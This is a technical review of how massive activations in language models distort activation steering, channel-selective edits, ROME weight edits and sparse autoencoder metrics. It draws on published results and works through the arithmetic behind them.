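In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the source of the hidden states used for steering. The source text was a prompt asking for the target behaviour, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as mentioning a given concept or adopting a style. The table gives the share of successful outputs, averaged over several ways of constructing the steering vector.

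| Source text | Last token, all models | Mean, all models | Last token, Qwen | Mean, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.506 | 0.400 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 | 0.210 | 0.527 |
| Answer | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.241 | 0.193 |

The first row fits the explanation that massive activations spoil the averages. The second row is hard to reconcile with it, especially for Qwen2.5-7B. That model has the largest massive activations of the three models Ye and colleagues tested for which earlier sections give sizes. A longer text dilutes the first token's value, which might help the mean slightly, but this cannot explain why the last-token score falls by half. Ye and colleagues propose that the useful information lies where the model is about to produce the behaviour. The last token of a prompt is such a point, but the last token of a finished answer is not. An average over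 prompt and answer includes several such points.

Their remedy, tail subtraction, supports this reading. They take the hidden state at the last token of a prompt that leads up to the behaviour, then subtract the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt without the instructions and examples that call for it. For mean-based vectors in Gemma, success rose from 0.288 with no subtraction to 0.601 with ordinary negative examples and 0.863 with tail subtraction. The corresponding scores in Llama were 0.168, 0.348 and 0.546. A first-token value cannot account for these gains, because tail subtraction does not use the first token's hidden state. Each score is the best over a range of layers and strengths.

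### How much unreliable steering this could explain

Steering vectors often fail on individual inputs even when they work on average. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In several datasets, the vector moved the model away from the desired answer on almost half the inputs. Some of the variation between inputs depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples were balanced between the two.

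Contaminated averages cannot explain these failures. Tan and colleagues read the hidden state only at the token for the chosen option, so the first token's massive activations never entered the vector. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. There would be no reason to expect this agreement if the failures depended on each model's own spike channels.

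Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 such datasets in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, again with CAA. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The similarity between directions is measured as a cosine, so a few outlier features could influence it, but first-token values could not.

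Braun also found that seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly. Steering can therefore tolerate some error in direction, which makes it harder to infer from a distorted vector alone that steering will fail.

No published study appears to have isolated massive activations as a cause of unreliable steering vectors. The arithmetic makes them a plausible cause when an editing method averages over whole prompts of unequal length, particularly in models whose massive activations reach the thousands. To test this directly, researchers could adapt the design of Xenos and colleagues so that the two sets differ in length instead of topic, then compare vectors built with and without the spike tokens.

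## How they change the effect of an edit

Each block reads an edited hidden state only after RMSNorm has rescaled it, so the effect of an added vector depends on how long the token's own vector is. With a steering vector $v$, the next block receives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+v) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h+v}{\lVert h+v\rVert}$$

Only the direction of $h+v$ survives this step. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, the edit turns the token's vector by an angle $\varphi$ with

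$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The table applies this to a steering vector of length 10 in LLaMA2-7B. The ordinary token's length of about 19 is illustrative rather than measured, like the length of 32 used earlier. It assumes that the token's channels follow a normal distribution with the measured median magnitude of 0.2. The last column gives the component along $v$ of the normalized copy, which has a length of 64.

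| Token | Length | Turn | Part along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 19 | 27.8° | 29.8 |
| First full stop or line break | 933 | 0.6° | 0.7 |
| First token | 3,044 | 0.2° | 0.2 |

Adding a fixed vector at every position therefore barely changes the spike tokens' keys and values, or the attention sinks that depend on them. This holds only between the step-up and step-down blocks. Before the step-up block, the first token has no massive activation yet, and an edit can weaken the one it is about to receive. For example, if the token's length is still 19 and $v$ is perpendicular to both the token and the trigger direction, the edit multiplies the cosine between the token and the trigger direction by 0.88. The amplifier's output depends on the square of this cosine, so it falls by 22%. After the step-down block, the added vector again makes up a large part of the token, but few attention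 blocks are left to spread it.

The pattern is reversed for a steering vector contaminated with the spike direction. At the first token, the contaminating part is parallel to $h$, so it doesn't change the direction of $h$. At an ordinary token, an error of length 10 along the spike direction adds about 26 and −15 to the two spike channels of the normalized copy, nearly half of what a spike token has there. This would move the token's key towards the sink's key, and some heads might start to attend to ordinary tokens as they do to sinks. An error of the opposite sign would move the key away from the sink's key. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and there appears to be no published measurement of it.

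### Which tokens receive the edit

Steering methods differ in the positions they edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) builds its vector from averages over all tokens and adds it to every position of the prompt. Massive activations can affect such a method when it constructs the vector, but they matter much less when it applies the vector, because the edit barely changes the direction of the first token's hidden state.

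*CorrSteer* (2025), which takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, edits only the positions that generate text, starting with the last token of the prompt. By then the model has computed and stored the keys and values of the earlier tokens, so the edit cannot change a massive activation at the first token. Other methods edit only the last token, which also leaves the first token's massive activation unchanged. Both approaches can still edit a spike token, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, if it appears in the generated text.

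Editing only the first token is the hardest case for a method that adds a vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the vector would need a length of about 1,600 to turn that token's hidden state by 28 degrees. The edit would affect other tokens only through the first token's key and value. A changed key could alter how much attention many heads give to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and a changed value would reach every token that attends to it. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the sink as a plausible target for intervention in vision-language models, partly because some recent work found structured information in it. In video generators, *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) sets selected massive activations to the largest response of their channel and keeps their sign. Neither approach relies on a vector of ordinary size to overcome a massive activation.

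### Choosing a strength

Vector lengths in the residual stream differ between layers and models, so a strength that works at one layer can be negligible or overwhelming at another. Xenos and colleagues therefore scale the edit to each token's own length, with $\hat v$ the steering vector at length 1:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

The tested values of $\alpha$ range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a given $\alpha$, an edit of length $\alpha\|h\|$ at right angles to $h$ turns every token's hidden state by the same angle, which is 26.6 degrees for $\alpha = 0.5$.

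A simpler method is to measure one typical length per layer and use it for all tokens. The result then depends heavily on the kind of average. Take a prompt with 99 ordinary tokens of length 19 and one first token of length 3,044. The mean length is

$$\frac{99 \times 19 + 3044}{100} \approx 49$$

and the root mean square is about 305. The table shows what happens to an ordinary token if the editor intends to add half its length.

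| Typical length | Value | Strength relative to the intended one | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 19 | 1 | 27° |
| Mean | 49 | 2.6 | 52° |
| Root mean square | 305 | 16 | 83° |

A hidden state rotated by 83 degrees keeps little of its original direction. An editor might conclude that the steering vector is harmful when only its scale is wrong. Setting the scale from the median, or leaving out the spike tokens, avoids this error.

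The lengths of hidden states vary far more across a whole prompt than at its last token. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this variation in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* as the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, expressed as a percentage. They measured it at 75% of the model's depth and averaged it over ten text collections.

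| Tokens measured | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 478.8% | 140.0% | 126.1% | 99.6% |
| End of prompt only | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 52.7% |
| Generated text | 11.0% | 12.5% | 89.6% | 21.1% |

These percentages give a rough idea of the scaling error in practice. If one token in $n$ is $\rho$ times as long as the others, and the others are all equally long, the relative standard deviation is

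$$\frac{(\rho - 1)\sqrt{n-1}}{n - 1 + \rho}$$

For prompts of 100 tokens, the measured values imply that the first token's hidden state is about 17 times as long as an ordinary token's in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 94 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An edit strength based on the mean length would then be 1.2 times as large as it should be in Llama and 1.9 times in Qwen. With the root mean square, it would be 2.0 and 9.4 times as large. These estimates assume a single spike token, and Qwen2.5-7B probably has more than one. They still suggest that the LLaMA2-7B example, where the ratio is 160, is close to a worst case.

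A single strength is usually adequate at the last token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the length of the last token's hidden state for 5,918 question-answer pairs. From layer 3 onwards, the relative standard deviation was between 1.7% and 8.5% in LLaMA3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. With a deviation of 8%, the turn in the example above would range only from about 26 to 30 degrees.

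Gemma-2-9B-it is an exception, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to the additional normalization after its blocks. With a 52.7% deviation in hidden-state length, an edit of fixed size would turn the hidden state by anywhere from 19 to 48 degrees, so scaling the edit to each token's length matters in this model even when only the last token is edited.

However, scaling the edit to each token's own length removes the first token's protection. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit adds a vector of length 1,522 to the first token in LLaMA2-7B. The two large entries of the normalized copy shrink from 55 and −33 to about 49 and −29, and a new component of 29 appears along the steering vector. This would change the key and value that many heads receive from their sink. Anyone who scales by length at every position should therefore exclude spike tokens or check what happens when they are included.

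### Rotation and fixed length

Some methods rotate a hidden state towards a direction without changing its length. They are based on two assumptions, that direction represents the concept and that changing the length makes the generated text worse. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

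The results supported the first part. Linear classifiers trained on hidden states scaled to length 1 detected the concepts about as well as those trained on the original states, while classifiers given only the length performed near chance. This is consistent with the design of pre-norm models, in which no block can read the length of a token's hidden state directly.

For the second part, they compared six ways of steering towards the same direction. Let $r$ be the length of the token's vector $x$, $s$ the unit vector in the concept direction, and $u$ the unit vector along the part of $x$ perpendicular to $s$. The concept score is the cosine between the edited vector and $s$, and $\gamma$ is its target value.

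| Method | Edited vector | Length kept | Turn depends on token length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $x + \alpha s$ | no | yes |
| Renormalized addition | $x + \alpha s$, rescaled to length $r$ | yes | yes |
| Matched addition | $x + \alpha_x s$, with $\alpha_x$ set to reach $\gamma$ | no | no |
| Spherical steering | $r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u)$ | yes | no |
| Fixed-angle rotation | $x$ turned towards $s$ by a set angle | yes | no |
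| Scaled spherical steering | $\beta r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u)$ | no, unless $\beta = 1$ | no |

The last column decides what happens to spike tokens. If $c$ is the token's concept score before the edit, matched addition needs the strength

$$\alpha_x = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

For $c = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, this is $0.98\,r$. In the LLaMA2-7B example, that is about 19 for an ordinary token and 2,980 for the first token. Keeping the length fixed does not protect the sink either, because spherical steering with the same target would reduce the first token's two large normalized entries from 55 and −33 to 39 and −23.

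At high targets, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition did, although both produce vectors that point the same way. Raising $\beta$ from 1, which strictly preserves the length, to 1.2 lowered the perplexity of spherical steering by a factor of about 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.7$, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity, so it can hold the added concept without displacing other information. This is hard to take literally, because RMSNorm gives the next block the same input whatever $\beta$ is. The length can matter only afterwards, when blocks add their outputs to the vector. One possible explanation is that rotation shrinks the token's original content to 71% of its size at $\gamma = 0.7$, while later blocks still add outputs suited to the full size. A $\beta$ of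 1.2 brings the original content back up to 86%, and matched addition leaves it unchanged.

This explanation is also incomplete. It implies that renormalizing after ordinary addition should do similar harm, but in the experiments, addition gave very similar results with and without renormalization.

Massive activations might also partly explain why fixed-angle rotation damaged perplexity far more than renormalized addition, although both preserve length. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this gap to how each method distributes the edit over tokens. The first token would be the extreme case, since renormalized addition barely turns it and fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other token. They describe their edit as acting at every token position during generation, and they do not report a comparison that leaves out the first token, which would show how much of the gap comes from that token.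 The first token cannot explain the whole gap in these experiments, because matched addition should also turn it a long way, yet perplexity under matched addition stayed comparatively low.

A rotation can also have little effect on spike tokens. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates only the part of a hidden state that lies in a fixed two-dimensional plane. If that part has length 20, no rotation can move the vector by more than 40, which turns a first token of length 3,044 by at most 0.8 degrees. A rotation could turn the token much further if the plane contained much of the spike direction. Editing the normalized copy instead of the residual stream would affect all tokens alike, because every copy has the same length before the learned gains are applied.

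### Edits far larger than natural changes

Even at tokens without massive activations, effective steering vectors can be much longer than the changes the model itself produces. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They used prompts with correct examples and prompts with the same examples wrongly paired, such as English words with the wrong Spanish translations. The change the model itself produces is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the final token.

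| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Median natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of copying in the correct hidden state once | 0.014 | −0.015 |

An effect of 1 means that an edit produces the same gain for the right answer as replacing the final token's hidden state with the correct one at the chosen layer and all later layers. Each figure comes from 64 new prompts. Natural size is therefore a poor guide to the strength a method needs, at least in these two settings. Shih and colleagues selected them because steering worked well there.

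Massive activations are unlikely to be the reason, because the edits were made at the final prompt token. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since the steering was applied at blocks 7 and 8, and a model that works out the task in later layers would show little difference between the prompts at that depth. The ratios also compare the vector with a difference between hidden states, so we cannot calculate how far the edits turned the hidden states without knowing their length.

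Shih and colleagues also subtracted the added vector at later layers. Subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect, and much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it late. The model had evidently not converted the edit into a lasting task state soon after the edit. Residual addition carries an added vector forward just as it carries a massive activation, so the vector can affect many later blocks.

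In the Llama model, four other directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect depended on the direction. In the Qwen model, three structured comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than that of the intended vector, and a random direction had an effect of 0.175. An editor who needs a very long vector should therefore test unrelated vectors of equal length before concluding that the concept caused the result.

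### Steering only the largest channels

Critical Dimension Steering edits only the channels with the largest activations, which are usually a concern when editing hidden states. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that these channels have large activations because they specialize in particular subjects, and they describe massive activations as interpretable controls. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question. For each subject, they used 50 questions to select channels and 50 others to test them.

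The method ranks channel $j$ by the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\big|\bar h_j(l,n)\big|$$

where $\bar h_j(l,n)$ is the channel's average over all tokens of question $n$ at layer $l$, and $L$ and $N$ are the numbers of layers and questions. The steering vector is the average hidden state over questions the model answers correctly minus the average over those it gets wrong. The edit sets all but the $k$ highest-scoring channels of this vector to zero before adding it.

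Roh and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero in every layer to show that single channels matter. The table gives average accuracy when they removed the most harmful channel for each subject, then the second most harmful, and so on.

| Model | No masking | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 10 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 56.53% | 41.97% | 46.81% | 52.39% | 54.25% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 73.30% | 21.97% | 38.67% | 68.98% | 71.97% |

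The drop to 22% in Qwen-3-8B, below the 25% expected from guessing, is too large to be noise. The small drops are less informative because the test has 50 questions, so each is worth 2 percentage points, and picking the worst of more than 2,000 channels will always find some that seem harmful.

The score finds the harmful channels without this search. On average, its top 100 channels in Gemma-2-2b-it included 89% of the ten most harmful ones. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the two highest-scoring channels lowered performance by 38 and 50 points, while removing the fifth lowered it by 0.2. This sharp difference is expected if massive activations act as constants, because zeroing a spike channel in every layer removes the signal that attention relies on. Damage from zeroing a channel does not show that the channel carries information about a subject.

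The activations themselves fit a mixture of the two views. Roh and colleagues list the tokens with the highest values in each channel of Gemma-2-2b-it, averaged over layers. These are five of the top ten channels for a biology question:

| Channel | Rank | Value at BOS | Highest value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 1 | 2,043.9 | 325.6 |
| 1393 | 2 | 40.6 | −11.3 |
| 535 | 6 | 932.1 | 15.2 |
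| 2106 | 7 | not in the top ten | 43.8 |
| 682 | 10 | 93.7 | 5.2 |

Channel 334 has the same value at the BOS token in all four biology and mathematics questions shown, so at that token it carries no information about the subject.

Channel 334 also has values between about 115 and 150 at many later tokens, including "biology", "Krebs" and "lipids". Its score averages 115 in biology, and the BOS token would contribute about 14 of that in a prompt of 150 tokens, so most of the score comes from ordinary tokens. By the definitions used here, the channel contains a massive activation and is probably also an outlier feature. Channel 535 looks much more like a constant. Its score lies between 11 and 17, and the BOS token would contribute about 6 of that.

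The best evidence that channels carry meaning comes from channels with much smaller values. Channel 2106 is highest at words such as "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol", and its variance is 80 in biology but 34 in mathematics. Its largest value in this question is about 44, which does not meet the definition of a massive activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three channels that Roh and colleagues interpret (4055, 1298 and 3516) are not among the spike channels listed earlier for that model family.

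Some of the interpretations need caution. The lists rank tokens by signed value, so for a mostly negative channel, such as 1393, they show the tokens where it is weakest. Roh and colleagues also excluded special tokens when they analyzed whole datasets, whereas the formula for the score averages over all tokens. Channel 334 ranks first in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science, so it cannot be specific to one of them, although it may mark topic words in general.

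A control experiment suggests that the channels are somewhat specific to their subjects. Removing a subject's third-ranked channel lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the third-ranked channel of a randomly chosen other subject. At rank 10, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8. The comparison does not include the top-ranked channel.

The main steering result is that the method beat steering with all channels in 34 of 57 subjects, lost in 5 and tied in 18. Average accuracy rose by 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 for all channels. These figures use the best setting for each subject. The selective method had 50 combinations of strength and $k$ to choose from, and the ordinary method had only ten strengths. Results with a fixed $k$ make the comparison fairer:

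| Channels edited | Average gain | Wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20, 16, 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23, 17, 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19, 12, 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18, 14, 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21, 11, 25 |

Steering 500 channels beats ordinary steering by 0.56 points, or about 16 of 2,850 questions. Steering only the 100 largest channels gives no advantage on average. If massive activations produced the benefit, it should not depend on adding hundreds of smaller channels. The question-answering test also has no control that steers the same number of random channels, so any benefit could come from editing fewer channels rather than from choosing large ones.

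Roh and colleagues repeated the test in other models, again using the best setting for each subject. The gain over ordinary steering was 1.9 points in both OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.0 point in Qwen-3-8B. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, and if OLMo-2-1B-Instruct has none either, the method can improve on ordinary steering without them.

This method computes its steering vectors by averaging over whole prompts, so the prompt-length error described earlier can affect them. If the questions answered correctly had 100 tokens and the others 120, the BOS token alone would add 3.4 to channel 334 of the steering vector. The selection step cannot remove this error because it keeps channel 334, which has the highest score.

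Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also edit few channels but ignore magnitude when choosing them. They count how often each channel's value is higher in a good answer than in the matching bad one, and prefer channels where the sign of the difference is most consistent. On yes-or-no questions in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, editing one coordinate of one attention head's output gave 74.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for a method that edits whole blocks and 70.5% without steering. They found that coordinate by searching over many, so its small advantage over editing whole blocks may be partly due to selection.

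Their method multiplies each chosen value by a factor, $x_i \to (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i$, so the edit grows with the value. Scaling a spike channel of the residual stream this way could do damage that adding a fixed number would not. In LLaMA2-7B, raising only the larger of the two massive activations by 50% would change their normalized values from 55 and −33 to about 60 and −23, which would alter the constant that attention uses.

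### Weight edits at the first token

Editing a model's weights can fail for a related reason. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a single stored fact by altering $W = W_{\text{down}}$ in one feed-forward block. It takes the intermediate units at the last token of the fact's subject as a key $k$, which is unrelated to an attention key, and makes the matrix return a new output $v^*$ for it:

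$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary and covary in general text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, while the outputs for keys unlike $k$ change little.

Some single ROME edits nevertheless made the whole model collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls them disabling edits and traces them to an inconsistency in the original code, which did not use the same key throughout the update. In some places the code used $\bar k$, an average over prompts with other text before the subject, and in others $k_0$, the key from the prompt without such a prefix. The denominator then becomes

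$$k_0^\top C^{-1}\,\bar k$$

The denominator is always positive with a single key, but it can come close to zero with two very different keys. If it is a hundredth of its usual size, the change to the weights is a hundred times larger.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), by Yang and colleagues and also known as *The Fall of ROME*, reports that in most collapse cases the subject is the first token of the prompt. When the prompt has no prefix, the subject sits at position 0, where its key differs greatly from the keys it has later in a text. Yang and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work.

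Massive activations are a likely cause. If the edited block comes after the step-up block, the first token's normalized vector is nearly the same whatever the word is, so its key should be too. A prefix moves the subject to a later position, where it usually has no massive activation and its key depends on its meaning. The faulty formula would then use one key that is nearly constant and another that depends on the subject.

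Yang and colleagues used prefixed keys throughout the update, which prevented the collapse. They also added a prefix when testing the edited fact, so that the key would resemble the one used for the edit. *Rebuilding ROME* came with code that corrected the inconsistent keys.

If an editor used the unprefixed key of a first token throughout, the formula would be sound, but the new output might also appear at the first token of unrelated texts, because their keys are nearly the same. An edit made with prefixed keys may instead have no effect when a text starts with the subject. In models trained with a BOS token, putting one before every text should avoid both problems, since the subject is then never first. This may be why Llama2-7b has a different pattern of collapse cases. Yang and colleagues could not explain that pattern, but the corrected method also prevents those collapses.

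## What they do to sparse autoencoders

Massive activations distort the two measures researchers use most to judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE): the share of variance it explains, and how much removing one of the SAE's features damages the model. An SAE rebuilds hidden states from a large dictionary of learned directions, called features (unrelated to outlier features). Researchers hope that features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a topic or grammatical number, so that they can edit a concept by editing its feature.

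For a hidden state $h$, a common type of SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the learned offsets $c$ give every feature a score. ReLU removes negative scores, and TopK keeps only the $k$ highest. The remaining scores are the coefficients $z_j$. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its feature's unit direction $d_j$ and adds the results to a fixed vector $b$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$.

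An editor can then amplify or ablate a feature:

$$h \to h + \alpha\, d_j \quad\text{(amplify)}, \qquad h \to h - z_j\, d_j \quad\text{(ablate)}$$

Amplifying a feature is ordinary steering with $d_j$ as the vector. Ablating a feature removes the amount of $d_j$ that the encoder assigned to it. This amount can be much larger than the component of $h$ along $d_j$, so ablating is not the same as projecting out $d_j$.

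Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many features as the model has channels, with 64 active per token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The first principal component of these hidden states accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, because a few vectors are much longer than the rest.

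### Variance explained

The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is its squared error divided by the total variance of the hidden states. Let $V$ be that variance and $w$ the share that lies along PC1. Split the squared error into a part $E_1$ along PC1 and a part $E_\perp$ in all other directions. The reported score and the score outside PC1 are then

$$U = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V}, \qquad U_\perp = \frac{E_\perp}{(1-w)\,V}$$

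An SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, since errors there cost the most during training. If $E_1$ is close to zero, dividing one score by the other gives

$$U_\perp \approx \frac{U}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.888%, so the reported score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and that the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked, six of which are in this table.

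| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, as reported | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The reported scores also rank the SAEs in the wrong order. The Qwen SAE has the best reported score of the six but is the worst outside PC1. The two Gemma SAEs, which have the worst reported scores, are better there than three of the others. Anything someone editing hidden states would want to change, such as a topic or a style, is likely to lie outside PC1, and the reported scores hide how well the SAEs do there.

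The size of the distortion depends on both the model and the length of the texts. For a Pythia-160M SAE released by other researchers, PC1's share fell from 88% with 128-token passages to 33% with 2,049-token contexts, and the ratio between the two scores fell from 8.1 to 1.5. Longer texts contain fewer first tokens per ordinary token. This dilution has much less effect in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1's share was still 99.8% with passages of up to 512 tokens.

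### Why the most damaging features differ between runs

To rank features by importance, Delisle and Tan replaced the hidden state with its reconstruction $\hat h$, set one coefficient at a time to zero, and measured the rise in the model's loss. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%. They then looked for each feature in an SAE trained with another seed, counting a direction as a match if its cosine similarity with the feature was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, the most important features recurred less often than random ones, contrary to what one would expect. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

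This happens because many different sets of features can rebuild the same direction. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and take two features

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

Suppose two features have decoder directions $\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With equal coefficients, their components along $u$ cancel, so coefficients of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ exactly reconstruct a signal of size $a$ along $v$. If $a = 100$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$, each coefficient is 250, and each feature contributes 50 along $v$ and 245 along $u$, with opposite signs along $u$. Another training run could reconstruct the signal just as exactly using a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, but its features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the first pair.

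Ablating one of the two features leaves 50 along $v$ and an uncancelled 245 along $u$. This produces an error of length 250, whereas ablating both features would produce an error of only 100. Ablating one arbitrary half of a cancelling pair can therefore do more damage than removing the whole signal.

Trained SAEs behave much like this example. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between $d_j$ and $v$, and found that features with intermediate alignment, starting at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, almost never recurred (0 to 2.6%). They call these features tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of all active features. For a group of PC1-aligned features in Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the components outside PC1 added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum, so these components nearly cancelled. The ratio was 1.9 in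 Gemma-2-9B and about 1 for random groups.

In another experiment, on GPT-2, removing only the part of each top feature's contribution along PC1, one feature at a time, raised the loss by a total of 0.06 over the top 50 features, while removing only the part outside PC1 raised it by 4.71. Normalization probably explains why the first figure is so small. Slightly shrinking a spike token's dominant component barely changes the direction of its hidden state, so the next block receives nearly the same input. An uncancelled component outside PC1 does change the direction, and therefore the key that attention heads use as their sink.

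The pattern reversed in Qwen-2.5-7B when all 50 features were removed at once. Removing only their parts along PC1 raised the loss by 4.4, and removing only the other parts raised it by 2.0. When the same parts were removed one feature at a time, the increases summed to 0.3 and 5.1, respectively. Cancellation would produce this reversal, because removing the whole set together leaves much less uncancelled and removes most of PC1 itself.

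The proof covers only an isolated signal along one direction, and real dictionaries have less freedom. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features from random starting points, keeping the rest of the dictionary fixed, in 40 attempts across eight models. None came within 1% of the original reconstruction error after the same number of steps. The other features seem to adapt to whichever tiles form first, so one run's tiles cannot directly replace another's.

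The simplest solution is a single feature that points along PC1. Four of the ten dictionaries had exactly one such feature, Gemma-2-2B had two, and these recurred in every run. Coefficients cannot be negative, so a signal that varies in both directions needs a pair of features, one along $v$ and one along $-v$. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 study cited by Delisle and Tan, found such pairs in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, among features that fire on a large share of tokens. Its title reflects the view that such features represent something real in the model. This is compatible with the finding that tiles are arbitrary fragments, because a feature that captures PC1 whole is stable.

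### Choosing a feature by ablation damage

Someone choosing a feature to edit may start with those whose removal hurts the model most, which in the affected models are tiles. A tile with an alignment of 0.04 has 98% of its length in directions orthogonal to PC1, and those directions depend on the random seed. Amplifying the tile would push ordinary tokens in a direction that another training run would not have produced.

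Descriptions of such features are also poor. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe the top 100 features from example texts and another use the descriptions to predict where each feature would fire. For GPT-2, the predictions scored 0.47, while guessing would score 0.5. Correcting for PC1 raised the score to 0.73. When the two models swapped roles, the correction raised it only from 0.67 to 0.72. The correction lowered scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

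Part of the problem comes from setting coefficients to zero. Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's coefficient, wherever it fired, with another nonzero value the same feature had taken elsewhere, and 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any other correction. A tile's coefficient is probably similar at every spike token, so this swap would disturb the cancellation only slightly. Replacing the coefficient with its average over all tokens, where the feature is mostly inactive, gave only 4%. Researchers who overwrote massive activations directly found a similar contrast. Using a typical value was harmless, but using zero, or a mean dominated by ordinary values, was not. Swapping in a nonzero value from the same feature does not work as well in every model, since in Pythia-1.4B it raised the share only to 27.5%.

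### Remedies and their costs

The simplest correction leaves the SAE unchanged and excludes from the ranking every feature whose alignment with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features. It requires computing PC1 from a sample of hidden states that includes the spike tokens.

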